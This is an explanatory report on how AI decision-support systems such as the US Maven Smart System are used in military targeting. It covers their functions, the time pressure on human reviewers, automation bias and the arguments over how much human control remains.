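# AI decision support on fast, hybrid battlefields: how people and machines share military decisions

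## What AI decision support is, and the battlefield it serves

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to organise data and offer assessments or options to the person making a decision. Armed forces use such systems to pick out possible targets, plan operations, forecast supply needs and watch for signs of attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts decision support among the most far-reaching military uses of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experimental study of how people respond to machine advice, notes that the United States is using AI decision support to get targeting information to commanders faster in its war against Iran.

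Suppose a drone films a possible missile launcher and the video reaches a corps headquarters. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in images) labels the object and puts a yellow box round it on an analyst's screen. The analyst reviews the label and decides whether to validate it. An officer then selects the launcher as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and shows the time, distance and fuel each would need. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the surveillance feeds. The launcher is invented, but the sequence comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on Pentagon demonstrations, company documents and press reporting. Demonstrations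 show how the designers intend the work to go, which may differ from what happens when headquarters staff are tired.

The yellow box can be wrong. If the object is a lorry loaded with pipes, the label is a *false positive*, meaning that an object or event has been wrongly flagged as a target or threat. The analyst's chance of noticing the error depends partly on *review time*, the working time a person has to check one recommendation. An analyst who confirms the label when other available evidence should lead them to reject it shows *automation bias*. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting the machine's output when it is right and there is good reason to accept it.

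### Six functions

Researchers have no agreed definition of these systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines them by six functions, and the launcher passes through all six.

The software has to *ingest* data, such as sensor reports, imagery, the positions of friendly units, weather, logistics records and social media, and connect it in a knowledge base that it keeps current. It has to *generate* information from that base to fit each user's job, so that an artillery officer sees the launcher with its priority and the units best placed to hit it. It has to *enable* users to build their own displays, reports and workflows. Once somebody has made a decision, it has to *automate* steps that carry it out, such as writing a correctly formatted fire order and sending it. It has to *share*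 all or part of the knowledge base with other authorised users, filtering by classification and need to know. It has to *interface* directly with the force's existing systems, so that nobody retypes the launcher's coordinates into the artillery computer.

Only one of the six functions, generating, gives advice. The other five bring data in and send orders out, and they may account for much of the time saved without any machine judgement. Automating happens after the decision, so a system with that function helps people decide and then carries out part of the action. This matters when judging how close the system is to being a weapon.

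Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the systems by output instead. Descriptive systems collect and present data. Predictive systems use patterns in past data to estimate what may happen next. Prescriptive systems recommend a *course of action*, one complete option for carrying out a mission, which a commander can choose or reject. Many systems do more than one of these, but the type of output still matters to the person using it. An officer looking at a map of sightings has to work out what they mean, whereas a ranked list of strikes already includes a judgment about what to do, and an officer who disagrees with it has to go back and reconstruct the problem.

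Researchers have criticized both "AI" and "support" in the term "AI decision support". Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that "support" assumes the software helps, when it can also weaken the human role. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object that "AI" covers so many kinds of system that a sound criticism of one may not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition tool and a supply scheduler fail in different ways and for different reasons.

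Machine help with military decisions is much older than the current models. Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. In the 1980s the US military fielded air defence systems, including Patriot and Aegis, that could use built-in expert rules to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Rule-based software gives the same output for the same input. For example, it might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a fixed formula. Machine learning replaced much of the rule-writing with training on large amounts of data, but made it harder to trace how an input led to an output. The Pentagon's Project Maven began applying machine learning to drone video in 2017. In the wars of the 2020s, Ukraine adopted a system called Delta and Israel used Gospel and Lavender. By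 the 2026 Iran war, Maven also contained a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.

### Where support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Decision support software, by contrast, is designed to let a person accept, revise or reject what it offers (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026, *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, stated the principle in March 2026, in a statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

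The distinction depends on how people use that power. Amoroso and colleagues, working from press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza, describe how it can weaken. The software proposes more targets than reviewers can study, but superiors expect them to keep up and start to judge them by output, so checks get shorter. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who approves a bad proposal can blame the software. The design hasn't changed and the approval step remains, but it no longer affects what happens, so for the people targeted, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon.

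A high approval rate does not prove that a headquarters has reached this point, because reviewers who examine every proposal from an accurate system will also approve nearly all of them. Careful review differs from rubber-stamping in how often reviewers stop the proposals that are wrong, and measuring that requires an independent record of the errors. Still, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported concern about rubber-stamping at a hearing in Washington in September.

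### The targeting cycle, the loop and the levels of war

The *targeting cycle* is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. In between, staff identify, analyse, track, vet and approve the target. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Approval therefore comes late in the process, and software used in the early steps affects which targets are put forward for it. A force's *tempo* is the rate at which it makes decisions and acts on them. Officers often picture this process using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's scheme, "observe, orient, decide, act", which a force repeats as events change. Staff can use decision support at every step.

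Like Boyd's scheme, the debate on human control uses the image of a loop. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it, and that person may have little time to do so. With a human off the loop, nobody approves or supervises the machine's actions. In the example of the launcher on the headquarters screen, a human is in the loop. If the launcher fires first and a defending battery intercepts the missile automatically while an operator watches, ready to stop the battery, the operator is on the loop. The battery then acts under *advance delegation*, which is permission given before an event for a machine to act within set limits.

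These labels identify a person's place in the process, but not how much that person contributes. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the human in the loop can be a reassuring presence with no effect on the decision. The image of a human in the loop also draws attention to the last step and away from earlier ones, such as preparing data.

The labels also leave unclear how much one approval covers. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation would go ahead on an AI's decision alone. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, Washington had not explained whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm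 every strike. In a campaign with hundreds of targets a day, confirming every strike is a very different job from approving the operation as a whole.

Armed forces also divide decisions by level. At the *tactical* level, they decide which weapon to use against which target in the immediate battle. At the *operational* level, they combine many such actions into a campaign, which involves ranking targets, assigning aircraft and moving ammunition. At the *strategic* level, leaders set aims and weigh how an adversary might respond, and software can help by running simulations or giving early warning. A September 2024 survey by Nadibaidze and colleagues found that most reported uses of AI in decisions on force were tactical or operational, and that few details existed about the strategic level.

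### Two meanings of "hybrid"

Most strategists use "hybrid" to describe the means of conflict. Armis et Litteris, a publication of Austria's Theresian Military Academy, says war increasingly combines military force with economic, technological and informational means. Hybrid CoE (2020), a European centre that studies hybrid threats, places much of this activity in the grey area between war and peace. It regards new technology as widening the attacker's reach, though the same technology may also help a defender recognise and counter an attack.

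Hybrid warfare is difficult for software that works by recognising things. Suppose a launcher appears at a border in peacetime, on a day when a drone's signal has dropped twice and a false video of an artillery attack is spreading online. A vision model may identify the launcher correctly without helping the officer work out whether the three events are connected or who is behind them. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on data and intelligence in hybrid warfare, argues that sensors can make a battlefield look transparent, but raw data is not yet intelligence, and the hard part is still understanding what the adversary intends. AI also speeds up disinformation, so it can add to the confusion it is supposed to clear. Sean Batir, a former technology chief on Maven, is more hopeful. He told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.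 CSIS repeats his claim without testing it, and Batir helped to build the system.

In its other sense, "hybrid" means that people and machines share decisions. *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, from the London defence institute RUSI, treats people and AI as sharing the work of thinking, even though a machine's processes are nothing like a person's. It cautions that machine support is likely to give more weight to what can be counted than to what cannot. In this report, a *hybrid battlefield* is one where the conflict mixes conventional force with cyberattack, sabotage and disinformation, and where people and machines both shape the decisions.

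Bode calls the result *distributed agency*, where agency is the ability to make choices and to act. The officer gave the order to strike the launcher, but the model's label had made the object a candidate, and the ranking had put one weapon at the top of the list. Before that, engineers had selected the training images and people had labelled them. Bode argues that the capacity to decide arises in the interaction among all of these, so studying the officer and the software separately won't reveal it. Some working arrangements leave more room for human choice than others, and the balance between human choice and the machine's output can shift as habits form.

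She contrasts this with a simpler picture she finds in American and British military writing, in which people stay in charge and use machines as tools, each doing what it does best. Decades of research on automation support the objection that using a machine to make up for a human weakness can create new weaknesses that nobody planned for. People who only monitor a system, for example, are known to lose vigilance. Distributed agency describes decisions without measuring them, and it leaves open how much people and machines each contribute in any particular headquarters. It is also a claim about influence, so an officer can still be held responsible for a strike that software helped to shape.

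### How much time a decision allows

The room for human judgement varies greatly between kinds of decision. In the table below, the machine's tasks in the first four rows follow Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and those for nuclear warning follow Amoroso and colleagues. The cyber row describes ordinary network defence. "Could" marks a proposed use. Three rows give no time because it varies too much from case to case.

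| Decision | Usual time available | Machine's part | Person's part | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Varies with the speed and range of the incoming weapon | Reports objects in the air that may be threats, and the units able to intercept them | Orders the intercept, or switches on an automatic mode beforehand | No single figure |
| Artillery | Varies with how long the target stays in place | Ranks likely threats and suggests firing units; sends the order after approval | Approves the target and the firing unit | No single figure |
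| Air planning | 72 hours from guidance to the start of flying | Could gather data on weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling, build the schedule and draft the orders | Sets the objectives and judges how to fly the missions | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| Ammunition supply | Units forecast their needs 24 to 72 hours ahead | Could keep a draft order up to date | Reviews the order and sends it | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
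| Cyber response | Varies with how fast an intrusion spreads | Flags unusual activity and proposes which computers to cut off | Decides whether to cut them off and whether a hostile state is responsible | No single figure |
| Nuclear warning | Typically under 30 minutes from launch to impact | Could pick out possible launches in sensor data | Judges whether the attack is real and whether to respond | Amoroso and colleagues |

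The figures in the table measure different things. Thirty minutes is a missile's flight time, and detection, checking, consultation and any order must all happen within it. Amoroso and colleagues call this an *inherent* scarcity of time. In their terms, the pressure on the reviewers in Gaza was *induced*, because it came from superiors who asked them to match the machine's pace.

The 72 hours of air planning come from the work of matching targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and tankers. Target development takes about 24 hours, and weapon and aircraft allocation another 30, with some overlap. A few aircraft on alert can deal with urgent targets sooner, but planners cannot handle dozens of targets that way. The timeline goes back to the Vietnam War, and US doctrine has kept it because the planning is complicated and the tools are limited. Software cannot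 lengthen a missile's flight, but better software could shorten the 72 hours, and commanders would then have to choose how much of the saved time to use for checking the plan and how much for striking earlier.

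## Why shorter decision time moves work from people to machines

The main military argument for handing work to machines is that the side that decides faster gains an advantage. Officers usually explain this with John Boyd's loop. A force *observes* by gathering information, *orients* by working out what it means, *decides* by picking a response and *acts* by carrying it out. Acting changes the situation, so the force has to observe again. Two opponents go through their loops at the same time, and if one finishes sooner, the other may respond to a situation that no longer exists.

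Suppose the crew of a missile launcher needs 20 minutes to set up, fire and drive away. A force that takes 30 minutes from first sighting to strike will hit the site after the launcher has left, while one that takes 15 will probably destroy it. Cutting the time further, from 15 minutes to five, adds much less benefit. In this example, the value of speed depends on how long the launcher stays in place, and most of the benefit comes from getting the strike time below 20 minutes.

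Planners in both the United States and China have taken up the idea. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, describes a US Defense Department plan to use AI to speed up its decision cycle relative to an adversary's, and an article in the Chinese army's newspaper predicting that AI will automate the OODA loop. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues more broadly that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks now move too fast for unaided people to follow, so the advantage shifts to forces that can act coherently at computer speed. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, went further at a company event, saying that a system that cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). Palantir builds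 Maven Smart System, so he has an interest in the claim.

### When recommendations arrive faster than people can check them

There are already far too few people to take the first look at sensor data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a deputy defence minister as saying that AI in Ukraine analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Software rarely replaces a careful human check in this work, because without it nobody would look at most of the material. The difficulty comes at the next step, when the software turns the data into recommendations that people have to review.

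A short formula gives the pressure on the reviewers:

**load = arrivals per hour × review hours per item ÷ number of reviewers**

The top of the fraction is the work that arrives each hour, and the bottom is the work the reviewers can do in that hour. At a load of 1, every reviewer is busy every minute. Above 1, the backlog grows for as long as recommendations keep arriving at that rate.

Reviewers can fall behind even at a load below 1, because recommendations tend to come in bursts. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and variable review times, the average wait for review is load ÷ (1 − load) times the average review time. That is four review times at a load of 0.8 and 19 at a load of 0.95. Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, but they still climb steeply as the load approaches 1. A headquarters that wants prompt and careful checks needs some spare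 reviewing capacity, even though it can look wasteful when few recommendations arrive.

Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock without breaks would have 28,800 minutes a day between them. The table shows how much time that leaves to review each recommendation, and what would happen if a proper check took 30 minutes.

| Recommendations | Review time available for each | Load with 30-minute checks | Reviewers needed on duty for 30-minute checks |
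|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 28.8 minutes | 1.04 | 21 |
| 5,000 a day | 5.8 minutes | 5.2 | 105 |
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 minutes | 25 | 500 |

If each check took 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers would fall 40 recommendations behind each day in the first row and 4,040 behind in the second. If the whole team were 20 people working eight-hour shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time, and the time available for each review would shrink to a third, or 24 seconds at 1,000 recommendations an hour.

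The example is illustrative, but its inputs come from published figures. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets they dismissed as well as those they chose. The daily figures come from the journalist Katrina Manson, who says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target doesn't mean that a person reviewed it or that anyone struck it.

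Nobody can calculate from these numbers how long an officer looked at a target in Iran. The real number of reviewers is not public, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the degree of human oversight there as unclear. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but staff may have prepared and checked many of them well before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that the targets might be old or that AI might have generated them quickly, according to a Russian news summary, Mail.ru's *FT*. Old targets would ease the time pressure on the day of the strike, but with the risk that a building's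 use has changed since staff checked it.

When the load stays above 1, a force has to add people, check less, delegate or accept delay. Adding people maintains pace and scrutiny, but training them takes time, and saving staff is one reason for buying the software. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed such a saving in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the current war one person did equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. If that is true, and the person worked 12 hours a day, each target got an average of about five minutes. Sankar is a vendor describing his own product, and his figure may leave out checks by other staff.

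Delaying a decision is tolerable when the target is a bridge, but not when it is a launcher about to drive off. Delay also creates a backlog. If software ranks the backlog and reviewers never reach the bottom, the software has in effect chosen which items get a human check.

Reviewers who see the queue growing can spend less time on each item without being ordered to. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. This is one person's experience and gives no error rate, but the formula helps explain why a conscientious officer might work this way.

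Delegation takes items out of the queue. Annett recommends moving authority back and forth as conditions change, with people in the loop for decisions that commit the force to something serious and on the loop where the machine's speed matters more. People would also work "near the loop", shaping the goals and thresholds that the machine applies. The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to notice that the situation has become more dangerous and take back control, probably when the staff are busiest.

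Software can also reduce the load by making each review quicker. A US Central Command spokesman defended the use of AI on these grounds to Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, saying that it does the initial screening and lets analysts concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift, analysing it. Software that halved the gathering time would free almost four hours per shift, and a force that kept its number of targets steady could spend all of that time on checking. If the same software also produced five times as many recommendations, each review would have to take a fifth as long to keep the load the same.

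### Why each side shortens its own checks

A force could avoid the problem by accepting only as many recommendations as its people can check, but this is harder if it believes its opponent won't do the same. Johnson cites several scholars who expect the apparent benefit of moving first to set off a self-fulfilling spiral. They see this as a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe and push it to take similar steps.

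A simple model shows when the spiral occurs. Two sides each choose between full and short checks. Short checks make a side faster but cause more errors. The faster side gains and the slower side loses, but if both choose the same type of check, neither is faster.

- If the gain and the loss are both larger than the error cost, short checks pay whatever the other side does. Both sides shorten, neither ends up faster, and both make more errors than if they had kept the full checks.
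- If the error cost is larger than both, full checks pay whatever the other side does, and there is no race.
- If the error cost lies between them, with the loss from being slower the largest of the three, each side does best by matching the other. Two careful sides will stay careful, but a side that expects its opponent to cut checks will cut its own.

In the last case the race can start from a mistaken belief, and evidence that the other side still checks could prevent it. That evidence is hard to get because satellite images, which can be used to count missile launchers, don't show how long an officer spends looking at a screen. A cautious planner may therefore assume that the other side has stopped checking. The model also includes only the errors that matter to the side making the decision. When the harm falls mainly on foreign civilians and comes to light months later, if at all, commanders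 may give it little weight and shorten checks more than the real harm justifies.

The race is therefore most likely where acting first brings a lasting advantage, a side that delays could lose its forces, and neither side can observe the other's procedures.

Waiting is better when the target will still be there tomorrow, when a force can absorb a first attack and still respond, or when more information is on its way. It is also better when acting could widen the war or when the enemy may be using false signals to provoke an attack. As a rule of thumb, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that new information will prevent a mistake, multiplied by the harm of that mistake, is greater than the harm caused by the delay. Suppose ten more minutes of drone footage would reveal, in one case out of 20, that a supposed launcher is a lorry carrying pipes. Waiting is then worthwhile if a wrong strike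 would do more than 20 times the average harm of waiting. A parked vehicle that threatens nobody easily meets this condition, but a launcher already raising its missile may not.

### Automation momentum

The race to decide faster gives a force a reason to shorten its checks, but reliance on software can also build up without anyone choosing it. A paper that NATO hosted in March 2026 uses the phrase "automation momentum", which fits this build-up. Faster analysis produces more recommendations, which leaves less time for each, so people rely more on the machine's summary. A staff that relies on the summary will find it easier to add another tool than to go back to working without one.

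Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe part of this process in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). As software does more of the work of combining evidence, operators may hand over their reasoning too. Repeatedly deferring to it can weaken their ability to assess a complicated case alone, and a more capable system may then displace more of their judgement, even though they formally stay in control. RUSI similarly worries that the technology may end up driving decisions when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds.

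The memo's central claim is that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In its example, the software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in the area. The software offers a weapon with a larger blast, and the officers and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the risk that the target will escape.

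The people discussing a target have a real and difficult choice to make, but the software has already placed that target high on its list, using its estimate of the harm. They may never discuss a target far down the list or an option the software dropped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Johnson quotes, argues that a system that selects what people see without disclosing what it left out has power over their "cognitive intake".

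Human staffs filter choices too. A commander who gets three plans from a planning team will not see the fourth one they threw away. However, the commander can ask the planners what they dropped and why, and one of them may disagree aloud. An officer can do the same with software only if the screen shows the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. A flaw in one model can also affect every list in every headquarters that uses it. The claim that software structures the choice is sound, because any ranked list has to leave something out or put it last. However, the memo doesn't measure how much people's choices narrow, which would take experiments.

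Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Under the workload formula, that rule multiplies the review hours per item. A ten-minute check at each of three stages would take half an hour per target, so 5,000 targets a day would again need 105 people on duty. A force that adopted the rule without hiring more reviewers would have to accept far fewer targets, which would also slow the momentum.

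### Whether speed wins

Boyd gave speed less importance than it has in the popular version of his loop. Johnson distinguishes the "simple" loop, four steps in a circle, from the "real" one that Boyd set out in a 1995 briefing. In the real loop, orientation matters most. It draws on culture, past experience and new information, and it affects what a force notices as well as what it decides. A staff convinced that the enemy will attack from the north will watch the north and read ambiguous movements there as preparations. Going through the loop faster won't correct that belief, and may only lead the staff to make its mistake sooner.

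Johnson reports that some critics think the loop has little use beyond air combat and cannot be properly tested. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt. On either view, the loop offers a reason why faster forces might win wars, but it is not evidence that they do.

Johnson argues that machines can't reliably do the orienting. Machine learning works from past data, and its predictions get worse where data are scarce, biased or open to enemy manipulation. Nuclear war is the extreme case, since a model would have to learn from simulations. An enemy will also try to change the rules once it understands how the software behaves. People can find the best explanation for something they have never seen before and notice that their aims have changed. Some questions in orientation are political, such as when to seek peace or escalate. Johnson concludes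 that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important, including in tactical decisions, because these can have strategic effects.

Johnson wrote in 2022 about narrow systems with fixed training data, before Maven had a large language model. Models trained on a much wider range of material may cope better with unfamiliar situations than those systems. He accepts that people also orient badly at times, and a tired staff with a fixed idea is a low standard for comparison. His article is theoretical and doesn't test people against machines, so it can't establish that automated orientation must fail. But an enemy who deceives and adapts is still a problem for new models as well as old ones. A government would also still have to decide which risks to accept, even with a better forecast of what would follow from escalation.

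Johnson also borrows an argument about accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step triggers the next with little slack, so an error can spread before anyone has time to respond. Removing pauses from a targeting process makes it faster but also more tightly coupled. A delay that looks inefficient may give someone time to reread the file and see that the coordinates are wrong. In a report on NATO, the Atlantic Council similarly warns that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation, though it doesn't add new kinds of vulnerability.

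Even fast, accurate analysis speeds up only part of the work. If a strike takes ten hours from the first request to impact, and analysis takes six of them, making the analysis ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 hours, a little less than half. Instant analysis would still leave four hours. Defense One (2026) lists what US staff do before a strike. Intelligence officers build a database of targets and a list of places not to hit, a "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which others use to write orders for the units. Maven shortens some of these steps, but the slowest of the others limits how fast the whole process can go.

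Ammunition may run short first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units that find and hit targets faster will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. For aircraft, the limit is the 72-hour planning cycle. In both cases, faster analysis alone adds targets that the force cannot yet act on.

Political approval is slower still, often for good reason. Boyd held that the fast rhythm of a force's lower levels has to fit inside the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the force loses its cohesion. If a headquarters finds another 500 targets, ministers who meet twice a day will not decide any faster. Either the strikes wait or the ministers approve them in bulk, perhaps by giving authority in advance. If they approve in bulk, the shorter decision time has moved work away from elected politicians as well as from analysts.

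Junior officers who understand their commander's intent can act without asking, which speeds up decisions and needs no software. Johnson fears that AI could undermine this practice. Generals with live, detailed feeds are tempted to direct small units from afar, which slows down any unit that has to wait for a general's view.

The war with Iran is the largest test so far of the case for speed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the campaign hit 13,000 targets in its first month, yet almost nine months after it began, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Hitting targets at this rate did not bring the victory that leaders had declared. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said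 that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. There is no comparable campaign to show whether a slower one would have gone better, and speed may have saved aircraft or helped destroy missiles before Iran could fire them.

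## How sensor data become a recommended target

Software turns sensor data into recommended targets in a series of steps, any of which can drop a real target or add a false one. The US system is the easiest to follow because officials and Palantir, its main contractor, have said the most about it, though both have reasons to present it favourably. The Pentagon's Project Maven produces the models that detect objects, and officers view and act on the detections in Maven Smart System.

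### From data feed to firing order

The platform first gathers data, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and the number has grown since. Many sensors use their own data formats, so analysts used to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff once moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

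Detection models then search the images. Engineers train these models on pictures in which people have marked tanks, lorries or buildings. In a new picture, a model marks areas that resemble its training examples and gives each one a label and a score. The score measures how strongly the area resembles those examples, not how likely the label is to be right.

An artillery crew can't act on a label on a video frame without knowing where the object is. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes how the early team paired its algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out an object's coordinates and shows it on a map. Software also has to match reports of the same object. Suppose a drone films a launcher at 10:02 and an antenna picks up a radio signal 200 metres away at 10:05. If the signal came from a farmer's radio, merging the reports would wrongly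 count it as evidence about the launcher. If it came from the launcher, keeping them separate could put the same target on the list twice.

The staff then narrow the list to lawful and valid targets, rank them by importance and match each with a weapon. A separate ranking orders the aircraft or guns that could hit a chosen target. Public accounts of Maven list the factors in the weapon ranking but not how much each one counts. This matters because a ranking that gives a lot of weight to speed will favour the closest weapon, even if a more distant one would do less damage to nearby houses.

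The platform sends the request up the chain of command for approval. If an officer approves an artillery strike, Maven passes the target and the order to the Army's artillery control system and later stores the damage assessment. That one approval covers several judgements, including what the object is, where it is, how much it matters and what should hit it. An officer who doubts only the location must be able to see where the coordinates came from.

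Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps tried the sequence in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite pictures and picked out an old tank, the soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the corps's first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

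Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project. Maven still reached more than 60 sites in 2018. Its breakthrough came in 2022, when the corps used it to send Ukraine the positions of possible Russian targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. NATO bought a version in 2025. The platform had more than 20,000 users that May, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, a figure that depends on Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

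### What language models added

Large language models work mainly with text, including the text that the rest of the system produces, so they help mostly after detection. In a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models are speeding up the work that leads to a decision, not finding the targets by computer vision.

An analyst can ask in ordinary words which vehicles returned to a depot at night during the past month, and the model can search thousands of detections for a pattern. Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, also list tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants, and applying the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is slow to do by hand. Military Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each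 strike. For a lawyer, reviewing a finished draft is a different job from starting with the evidence, because the model has already selected the facts that support the strike.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's vision models, wants to go beyond recognising objects. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told Defense One (2025) that future models could detect anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that suddenly becomes busy. Detecting them requires a good record of what is normal at each location. An anomaly may also have a harmless cause, so it is a reason to look again but not yet a target.

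Manson reports that the number of targets rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, which is the main public figure for what language models added. CSIS gives the same fivefold gain, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, and traces it to one unnamed NGA official in Manson's book. The two figures probably share an origin and should count as one piece of evidence. Together, they imply about 100 targets a day before Maven. They do not show how many staff took part or how many of the 5,000 targets were correct. If the error rate stayed the same, the number of mistakes would also have risen fivefold.

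The figure also applies to a particular model. After a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and CSIS found it unclear which model would replace Claude in Maven. Another model may summarise the same evidence differently, so the Pentagon would have to measure speed and errors again.

### Twenty people and two thousand

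Probasco claims that about 20 people using Maven matched the "performance" of a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, which could mean the number of targets, the speed or the accuracy. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The paper was meant to explain how the corps built the system, and it leaves out operational details as unsuitable for publication.

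Later accounts differ on the details. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the analysis to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory working with their own centre and date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The laboratory had some connection to Maven already, since Kraus reports that the project's director began working with it in 2018 on an early platform for displaying Maven's detections.

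The comparison covers fast targeting for artillery and other weapons, not the planning of a whole campaign or the 72-hour schedule for aircraft. In these exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, staff take targets from detection to firing. The two staff counts may also differ in whom they include. Probasco wrote that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include people who supported it from elsewhere. The 20 are the people in the targeting cell, who also had help from at least 21 software and AI companies that took part in developing the system.

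An exercise is also easier than a war. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Nobody is trying to kill the staff, the targets do not move into a street full of civilians, and software developers are on hand when something breaks. The 2003 cell worked against an enemy who was trying to survive. Satellites, networks and ordinary computers also improved in the two decades between the 2003 cell and the exercise. Probasco notes that without Maven the Army's artillery coordinators have no easy access to satellite data, so part of the gain may come from better access to images rather than AI. A fair test would give similar teams the same scenario and switch on the detection models for only some of them.

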